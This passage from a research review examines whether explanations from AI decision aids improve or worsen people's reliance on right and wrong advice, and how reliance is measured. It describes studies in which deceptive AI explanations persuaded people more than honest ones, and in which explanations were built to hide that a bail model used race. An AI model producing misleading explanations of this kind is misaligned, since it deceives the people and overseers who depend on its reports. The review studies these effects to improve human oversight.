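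According to the paper, this happened because both displays described how the aid had reached its advice but provided no further evidence about the car. Knowing that an aid gave great weight to a car's mileage, for example, does not help a buyer discover that the mileage is false. The same limitation affected students who saw weather data that agreed with a wrong snow forecast.

### When people reject too much right advice

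If explanations make people follow an aid more, they can help people who follow it too little. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite controlled studies by Cabitza and colleagues (2026) in which aids gave doctors a second opinion, and disuse was more common and more consequential than overreliance. Bjelogrlic and colleagues also cite evidence that novices tend to rely on aids too much because they are worse at detecting errors, while experts may rely on them too little.

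The experiments on overreliance also show signs of under-reliance. When people adjusted the model's predictions for ordinary apartments, they made them less accurate. Explanations of correct advice substantially reduced under-reliance among medical students who had initially chosen the wrong drug.

Deciding before seeing advice does not reliably protect people from overreliance. Dzindolet's students answered first and then mostly preferred their own answers to the aid's, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. But the Chinese medical students also committed themselves before seeing the advice, and they still followed most of the wrong advice.

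Under-reliance can also be more common than over-reliance because an accurate aid gives people more chances to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. If an aid gives 100 pieces of advice and 95 are right, an operator who rejects a tenth of the right advice and accepts all of the wrong advice makes nine or ten errors of under-reliance and five of over-reliance. By error count, under-reliance is the larger problem, even though the operator never caught the aid in a mistake. Which problem matters more depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

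Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Putting more effort into verifying the advice reduced complacency.

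Romeo and Conti's review supports the main finding of the individual experiments, but it is less useful for judging the balance between overreliance and under-reliance. They searched for studies of automation bias, overreliance and cognitive bias, and excluded work on trust calibration that did not address automation bias, so they could easily have left out studies in which explanations led people to stop rejecting good advice. They also excluded conference papers, including those reporting Zhang's and Bansal's experiments.

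## Why a convincing explanation raises trust in wrong advice

Operators usually become more confident in advice when they read a convincing reason for it. How much their confidence should rise depends on how often the aid gives equally convincing reasons for wrong advice. If wrong advice comes with a convincing reason as often as right advice does, the reason is no evidence that the advice is right.

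Suppose an aid is right 80 percent of the time, and its explanations are convincing for 90 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. In 100 cases, the operator can expect this:

| | Right advice (80) | Wrong advice (20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing explanation (88) | 72 | 16 |
| Unconvincing explanation (12) | 8 | 4 |

Of the 88 convincing explanations, 72 come with right advice, which is about 82 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

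*P*(right, given a convincing explanation) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82.

A convincing explanation should therefore raise the operator's confidence by only two points. An operator whose confidence jumps to 95 percent overtrusts the aid, expecting four or five errors in those 88 cases when there are 16. That confidence would be justified only if the aid gave convincing explanations for at most about 19 percent of its wrong answers.

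An unconvincing explanation is stronger evidence than a convincing one, since it lowers the chance that the advice is right to 67 percent. The advice is still probably right, so an unconvincing explanation, like a low-confidence label, mainly helps the operator decide what to check more carefully. If a designer revises the explanations until 99 percent of them are convincing, whether the advice is right or wrong, they no longer help the operator distinguish right advice from wrong.

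The numbers above are invented, but people do often find little to object to in explanations of wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw explanations overrode only 37.7 percent of the wrong advice, about the same share as people who saw no explanations.

Explanations of wrong answers can be more convincing than explanations of right ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were. After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. Some also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. Explanations of wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more than explanations of right verdicts did, and more than wrong verdicts alone. In a setting like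 this, a persuasive explanation would be a reason to doubt the verdict.

Danry and colleagues selected the explanations for quality, so their result shows how persuasive such explanations can be at their best. Some of the labels may also be wrong. In one example, the paper labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If other items had the same fault, some "deceptive" explanations persuaded people because they were correct.

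### Giving any reason at all

Some researchers suspect that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The usual evidence is a photocopier experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason, some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

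| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but each of those groups had only 15 or 16 people. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) pools small and big favours and gets agreement rates of 37.5 percent with no reason, 50 percent with the empty reason and 62.5 percent with the real one. The empty reason adds 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 11 points, so the true effect could well be zero.

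*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports similar experiments that Folkes ran at copying machines, which did not replicate the result. People agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they had evidently listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is a reasonable reading of their own table, since the empty reason made no difference to big favours, but it is a much weaker claim than the one most people remember.

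Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the effect of empty explanations in a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight, and it recommended salad for lunch even though she disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. On a five-point scale, the median agreement with a statement of trust in the algorithm was 3 with no explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones.

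With ten people in each group, a split of four to none would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a claim that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have believed that claim about the salad rather than responded to the word "because".

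Other experiments suggest that a poor explanation can be worse than none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation lowered trust in a highly accurate classifier. For *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to pick out winning and losing Eurovision songs. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations.

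So people seem to judge the reasons they read, at least roughly. Danry and colleagues also found that people considered explanations less credible when the stated reason did not support the verdict. This protects people against bad arguments, but they can still accept a wrong answer when the stated reason appears to support it.

### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can also leave people thinking they understand more than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated a related effect in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they asked people to rate their understanding of 48 everyday things, such as zippers and can openers. After writing a step-by-step account of how four of them worked, people rated their understanding lower. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and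 Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

Some studies of illusory understanding test what people think they can explain themselves, whereas an operator receives an explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, because they assume that knowing what happens means knowing the mechanism behind it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

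A review by Hoffman of 34 explainable AI systems, cited by Afroogh and colleagues, found that most gave shallow and inadequate explanations. Someone who learns that an aid gave most weight to a shadow on an X-ray may feel that they know why it diagnosed a tumour. But they still don't know how the aid distinguishes a tumour from a scar, which they would need to know to catch a mistake.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which explanations with examples seemed to make an aid's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong advice. In another experiment, reported in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation in a decision aid for clinicians. Users found two of the kinds easier to understand, but explanations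 could still lead to overreliance.

Neither result shows that feeling informed caused the overreliance. Researchers could test this better by asking some operators to explain the aid's reasoning in their own words before they decide, as Rozenblit and Keil did with zippers, and checking whether those who discover they can't do it become less willing to accept wrong advice.

People can also overtrust an aid without the illusion of understanding it. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the model's formula did understand the model better, but they still corrected its worst error less. Someone can know how an aid reaches its answers without knowing whether a given answer is right.

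### The effort of checking

Perhaps people could catch more errors but don't think it worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one they could reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent people scored alone in pilot tests.

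Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anybody who traced it could find the error. Others read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). The main results were these:

| Change | Maze | Overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing the route on the maze, compared with no explanation | Small (10 × 10) | No difference |
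| The same | Medium (25 × 25) | No difference |
| The same | Large (50 × 50) | Lower |
| Drawing the route, compared with listing directions | Medium and large | Lower |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, compared with 1 cent | Large | Lower |

In a small maze, finding the exit is about as easy as checking the AI's route, so the route saves nobody any work. In a large maze, tracing a line is much quicker than searching. Written directions are tedious to follow in a maze of any size, and they did not reduce overreliance at all compared with having no explanation. They didn't increase it either, which is further evidence against the idea that any explanation at all raises trust. (Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the drawn route to help in medium mazes too, and it didn't.)

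The size of the bonus could affect whether checking is worth a worker's time. If one suggestion in five is wrong, catching every error is worth about 10 cents per maze when the bonus is 50 cents, and a fifth of a cent when the bonus is 1 cent. The studies normally paid $4 for 20 minutes, so 10 cents equals 30 seconds' pay and a fifth of a cent equals less than one second's. A worker on the 1-cent bonus who cared only about money should not have checked anything.

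In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. This group had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. With so few cases, the true rate of following wrong suggestions could be as high as about 6 percent, even if we treat every suggestion as independent. But the result suggests that people will reject wrong advice when they can see the error at a glance.

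Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued the explanations by offering them less pay for doing a maze with an explanation. On average, workers gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for an explanation in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

This account helps explain many disappointing results. If checking a written argument takes as long as answering the law school question oneself, most people will do neither. Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few explanation techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task.

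These results call for some caution. The experimenters did not randomly assign workers to written directions or drawn routes, since those who read written directions joined later. They also deliberately excluded trust as a factor, for instance by never stating how accurate the AI was, so the results don't show how much trust matters. And the explanations were ideal, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault.

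The effort of checking explains why explanations often fail to help, but not why they sometimes do harm. A person who skips an explanation to save time should treat the advice as they would without one. The Chinese medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study had less confidence in the correct drug when wrong advice came with an explanation, so something in the explanations must have persuaded them.

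### Explanations that leave out what mattered

Effort also doesn't help an operator when the explanation omits the real reason for the output. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built such explanations. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include past jail time and past failures to appear in court.

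Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, which the students wanted excluded, and left out the two facts they wanted included. Its predictions were correct about 83 percent of the time. They also wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated its predictions. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

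| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would deploy the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail and court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

A stand-in model built to explain predictions about defendants can leave out race and still match those predictions, because other facts about a defendant correlate with race. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from one ethnic group, and they all live in a postcode with no other residents. The rule "refuse applicants from this postcode" then matches the model on every applicant without mentioning ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it agrees with the model perfectly. The usual check on a stand-in model,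 which tests how well it predicts the original model's outputs, would not reveal the problem.

All the students had at least some familiarity with bail decisions, and 16 said they knew the subject in depth. The instructions also warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students knew from their expertise what warning signs to look for, but the misleading rules contained none. Of six other students who could explore the model through several different explanations, only one trusted it.

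The groups had only about ten people each, but the gap between 9 and 88 percent is too large for that to explain. A more serious limit is that the students judged whether to deploy a model, and never had to accept or reject its advice about a particular defendant. Also, their objection was to the model's fairness, and hiding its use of race did not make it less accurate. The result is therefore evidence that explanations can create unwarranted trust, but not direct evidence of overreliance. It also gives transparency some support, because nearly all the students who saw the real rules refused to trust the model.

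An explanation can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a stand-in used to explain an opaque model reproduced it completely, the model would no longer be opaque and the stand-in would be unnecessary. Any stand-in that people use must therefore be unfaithful in some respect, or faithful to an unknown degree.

### Explanations that make advice cheaper to verify

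Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose judging whether an explanation will help with a decision by whether it lets the person verify the answer. They think it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the aid works.

An aid asked where Albert Einstein was born might answer "Ulm" and highlight a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The reader can check the answer in a few seconds, and the same sentence would expose a wrong answer such as "Munich". This holds even if the aid produced its answer in some other way and looked for the sentence afterwards. In the terms of the Bayes example, wrong answers would hardly ever come with a convincing explanation.

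Suppose an aid predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and explains that it gave most weight to the defendant's age and previous arrests. A judge can confirm both facts and agree that they matter, but still not know whether this defendant will reoffend, because many young people with previous arrests don't. The explanation would be the same whether the prediction was right or wrong, and better wording couldn't change that, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

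Fok and Weld compare the first kind of task to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match can take a very long search, but anyone can quickly check a finished map. The maze is similar, although how easily an answer can be checked depends on the question. A drawn route proves that an exit is reachable, but it does little to show which of three exits is nearest. For that, Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each of the three.

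When people can verify answers, even a poor aid is useful. Suppose a person sorting pictures into 1,000 categories is right 80 percent of the time alone, and their aid is right 10 percent of the time. If the explanations show them exactly when the aid is right, they can take its answer in those cases and work out the rest themselves. Their accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the advice in five of these, and in all five the person and the aid together did better than either alone. The combination did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw the advice and its confidence without an explanation.

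The pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The evidence would be stronger if someone classified the explanations first and then predicted the outcomes. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to this in their maze studies, where they varied how hard an explanation was to check and mostly got the results they expected. I find it hard to think of a result in the earlier experiments that contradicts the argument, but it doesn't fully cover some of them, because being able to verify advice isn't enough if doing so takes too long. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the display for uncrewed vehicles showed the evidence of every error, and people still caught no more of them.

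An explanation can also look verifiable because it includes specific details, even though readers can't check them without leaving the page. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, one explanation supported the false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by mentioning a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, people who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. Looking at the evidence may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the AI may have been more inclined to look.

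### When deference is reasonable

If an aid is usually right and its advice is hard to check, accepting the advice may be sensible. Fok and Weld therefore object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical details, the aid predicts that both will default, and only one does. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have accepted the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nothing distinguished the two at the time. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the operator can expect the aid to do better than the operator would alone. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time should defer to an aid that is right 99.999 percent of the time, and doing so is still appropriate on the rare occasion when the aid is wrong.

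This is a fair objection to blaming an operator for a single error. The usual definition is still useful for counting errors over many cases, as most of the experiments do. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) makes the related point that people may need trust because some things are too difficult to explain to them.

Moray made a similar defence of operators who rarely checked reliable machines. But saving effort and trusting too much can look the same from outside, and one can lead to the other. Suppose accepting wrong advice costs $100, and a check that would reliably expose the error costs $10. An operator who puts the chance of an error at 20 percent should check, because the expected loss from not checking is $20. If a fluent explanation wrongly persuades them that the chance is only 5 percent, they will calculate an expected loss of $5 and skip the check, having weighed the costs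 correctly but underestimated the chance of an error.

Asking operators how likely the advice is to be right, and paying them for honest estimates, can separate overtrust from saving effort. If an aid is right 80 percent of the time, someone who is only saving effort will accept its advice and put its chances at 80 percent, while someone who overtrusts it will give a higher figure. The Chinese medical students, who were paid this way, overrated the aid with or without explanations, which saving effort can't fully account for.

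Another way is to make checking effortless. A person who skipped the check only to save effort should reject wrong advice once the error is easy to see, as people did when the route through the maze turned blue. But some operators in the older experiments on fault diagnosis accepted a wrong diagnosis even after calling up the readings that contradicted it. The difference may be that people could see the error from the blue line but had to interpret the readings to find it.

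Raising the stakes is a weaker test because, although people who save effort should check more when errors cost more, as the workers with the 50-cent bonus apparently did, biased people may also try harder for money. A large experiment with empty explanations would be more informative. Such explanations contain no evidence and make nothing easier to check, so if they led people to accept more wrong advice, neither sound inference nor saved effort could explain it. Eiband and colleagues had the right design for this, but would have needed several hundred people and an explanation that contained no assurance about the salad.

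## Measuring reliance since 2021: telling more trust from better judgement

An experiment can show that explanations raise trust, agreement and accuracy without showing whether anyone became better at spotting wrong advice. Suppose an operator handles 100 cases with an aid that is right in 80 of them. Each case has two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always means choosing the right answer. The operator works through one set without explanations and an equally hard set with them, losing five points for accepting a wrong answer and one for rejecting a right one.

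| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Agreement with the aid | 70 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 76 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Total cost of errors | 70 | 88 |

With explanations, the operator accepts 12 more of the 80 right answers and 6 more of the 20 wrong ones, so correct decisions rise by 6. Sensitivity still falls, because acceptance rises by 15 percentage points for right advice and by 30 for wrong advice.

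The explanations help if both errors are equally bad, but they do harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one. A study that reported only accuracy would show the gain but not the possible harm. Even the gain in accuracy isn't evidence of better judgement, because an operator who accepted everything would get 80 right.

Agreement is no more informative. A researcher who thought the agreement rate should match the aid's accuracy would see a slight improvement, because the rate went from 10 points below the accuracy to 8 points above it. If the operator's trust also rose, a study that reported only trust could not show whether the increase in trust was deserved.

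The simplest remedy is to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, because the rest of the table can be calculated from those two rates, the aid's accuracy and how serious each error is. This approach needs a lot of data, though. With only 20 pieces of wrong advice, chance alone could easily produce the fall in sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.44. An experiment would need about 35 such operators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size, and more if the operators differed much from one another.

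### What a trust rating can show

Trust ratings have no natural unit, so researchers usually compare them with each other. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and found that researchers most often took trust to be calibrated if people rated their trust in a reliable system higher than in an unreliable one. It points out that this comparison shows only that people can tell the systems apart. People who give 6 out of 7 to a system that is right 90 percent of the time and 5 out of 7 to one that is right 60 percent of the time may still overtrust both. In Lee and See's terms, the comparison measures resolution but not calibration.

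Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how capable the system is. Only two medical papers met their criteria. Many other medical papers aimed to increase trust regardless of what the system could do.

Asking for percentages makes trust easier to compare with performance, but researchers still have to choose which measure of performance to use. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer. For each prediction, people used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with several benchmarks, including precision (the share of the AI's cancer warnings that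 are right) and recall (the share of cancers it finds). If precision were 60 percent and recall 80 percent, a trust rating of 70 would be too high compared with precision but too low compared with recall.

The ratings came closest to the AI's accuracy on the cases each person had seen, but Ventura and colleagues suspect this match may be due to chance. People hardly distinguished between the three questions, and their answers correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Their trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising if they never learned the correct diagnoses.

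Even a good measure of trust would be a poor substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's scores on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

### When it pays to accept more advice

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (the ability to tell correct work from incorrect work) from bias (the general tendency to accept or reject). Bias in this sense is not necessarily a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work. It describes overreliance as a threshold for accepting work that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

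The best threshold depends on how often the aid is right and what each error costs. An operator should accept advice when the evidence in the case favours "right" over "wrong" by a ratio of at least

β = [*P*(wrong) / *P*(right)] × [cost of accepting wrong advice / cost of rejecting right advice].

For an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, β is 0.25 if accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful. The operator should then accept the advice unless the evidence is more than four to one against it. If accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, β is 1.25, and the operator should accept the advice only if the evidence favours it by more than 1.25 to one.

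The bias measure *c* gives the operator's threshold on the same scale as the ideal threshold, (ln β)/*d*′. Negative values mean a tendency to accept. In the example, *c* moves from −0.34 without explanations to −1.06 with them. At the operator's original sensitivity, the ideal is about −2.1 when both errors are equally harmful and +0.33 when accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. The change in *c* therefore brings the operator closer to the ideal in the first case but further from it in the second.

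Benk and Miller (2026) found a shift in bias that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, with or without explanations. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, and the estimated shift was larger with explanations (0.34) than without them (0.19). People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but needed no more or less evidence.

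Benk and Miller worry that a forensic analyst with a lowered threshold would accuse more innocent people. That's a fair concern for accusations, but their figures do not show that the shift was a mistake. In their model, people without AI were very reluctant, with a threshold of about 1.2, and a lower one may have been closer to the ideal for a word puzzle.

The measures can also fail when counts are small. If an operator sees four pieces of wrong advice and accepts them all, the acceptance rate is 100 percent and *d*′ has no finite value. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the total, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent.

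### First answers and final answers

Accepting right advice is not always reliance, because the operator may have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by asking people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the aid's answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right.
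- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong.

Someone with perfect judgement would score 100 percent on both measures. Cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice are excluded because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on themselves.

The totals in the worked example could come from these first answers, if the operator never abandons an answer that the aid confirms:

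| First answer | Advice | Cases | Ends with the aid's answer, without explanations | Ends with the aid's answer, with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 4 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Explanations raise RAIR from 17 to 67 percent and lower RSR from 83 to 33 percent. The operator switches in a sixth of the disagreements without explanations and in two thirds with them, whether the advice is right or wrong. So this operator can't tell good advice from bad in either condition, which was not apparent from the acceptance rates. The sensitivity of 0.67 came entirely from the operator's own first answers, which matched right advice more often than wrong advice. It fell because the explanations led the operator to give up more of those answers.

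The switch fraction, a common measure, would not detect this. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 study of how people's views of their own competence affect reliance, defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which a person changes to the aid's answer. Here it rises from 17 to 67 percent, which shows that the operator defers more often but does not show whether they defer in the right cases.

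Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI's advice was right for half of them. About half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | Without highlighting | With highlighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
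| Trust (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Trust barely changed, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people agree more, because RSR did not fall significantly. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The gain in RAIR was borderline significant, and the data are compatible with RSR having fallen by up to about ten points, as much as RAIR rose.

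They also take the RSR of 72 percent as a sign that people without highlighting could recognise wrong advice. But by their own figures, these people mostly kept their first answers, switching to wrong advice 28 percent of the time and to right advice 30 percent of the time, which suggests that they were not recognising wrong advice. RSR and RAIR have to be read together, because someone who rarely changes an answer scores well on RSR, and someone who readily follows advice scores well on RAIR.

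An experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found a clearer trade-off. People whose explanations included examples had higher RAIR than people whose explanations only showed features, but lower RSR than people given no explanation.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI disagreed with their own judgement, people adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong, a sensitivity of only about 0.43. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and use advice too little overall.

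Asking people for a first answer can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the harm from showing people the model's formula disappeared when they made their own estimates first. The method also doesn't work when people have no first answer to record, such as when a pilot hears a fire warning.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

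Case-by-case counts of overreliance can also be misleading. With explanations, the operator in the example makes 24 errors, four more than if they had accepted all the advice. Yet 16 of the 24 come from accepting wrong advice, so overreliance looks like the main problem. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the same contradiction in published studies, where people do worse than the AI would alone, apparently because they accept too much of its advice.

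*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates how often people follow the aid from whether they follow it in the right cases. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the aid when its answer differs from their own. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the one with the better expected result.

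Suppose that 20 of the operator's 36 disagreements with the aid involve sharp photographs and 16 involve dim ones. The aid is right in 18 of the sharp cases and 6 of the dim ones, and the operator's first answer is right in the rest. An ideal decision-maker would follow the aid on sharp photographs and the operator on dim ones, getting 28 of the 36 right. Adding the 56 cases in which the operator and the aid agreed on the right answer gives 84. Always following the aid gives 80, which Guo and colleagues call the baseline.

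The framework also needs an ideal decision-maker who follows the aid exactly as often as the operator does but chooses the best cases for it. The shortfall from 84 then divides into two parts:

| Correct decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal decision-maker | 84 | 84 |
| Ideal choice of cases at the operator's reliance level | 72.8 | 83 |
| Operator | 70 | 76 |
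| Reliance loss | 11.2 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 2.8 | 7 |

Without explanations, the operator's main problem is following the aid too rarely. With explanations, they follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Telling them to trust the aid more or less would now gain one correct decision at most, whereas learning to distinguish sharp photographs from dim ones could gain seven. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between 84 and 80, so that they can compare experiments with different tasks.)

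They found this second pattern when they reanalysed the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. This changes Bansal and colleagues' diagnosis that explanations failed to help because they encouraged overreliance.

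In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would gain little from also using people's answers. Stating the AI's accuracy still led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words did, and the reliance loss was similar.

The framework also has weaknesses. An operator who never follows the aid has no discrimination loss, however poor their judgement, because they never choose cases in which to follow it. The ideal is also hard to estimate when every case is a different text. The main calculation then assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows which answer is right, which exaggerates how much a real person could gain. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

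They also note that an explanation computed from the case and the advice gives no new information to an ideal decision-maker, who already has both. It can only help people who would otherwise miss or misread something. They suggest that explanations should instead show how the aid's advice relates to the truth, for instance by identifying the kinds of cases where the aid tends to fail.

### What researchers report

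Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) found in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that nearly 40 percent of the papers they reviewed measured appropriate trust with self-reports, about 26 percent with behaviour, and nearly 20 percent with both. The rest had no user study. A third of the user studies measured trust only once, so they could not show whether it changed with experience. About two thirds recruited people without expertise in the task. Most studies put something at risk, usually points or a bonus, but only one involved a dangerous task, taking apart vehicle batteries.

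Behavioural measures have since become more specific. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018 and counted what each reported:

| Measure | Experiments (of 22) |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement with the aid | 8 |
| Switching to the aid's answer | 8 |

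These counts make the field look better than it is, because the review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Of the 22 it included, 20 used lay participants and seven only simulated the AI.

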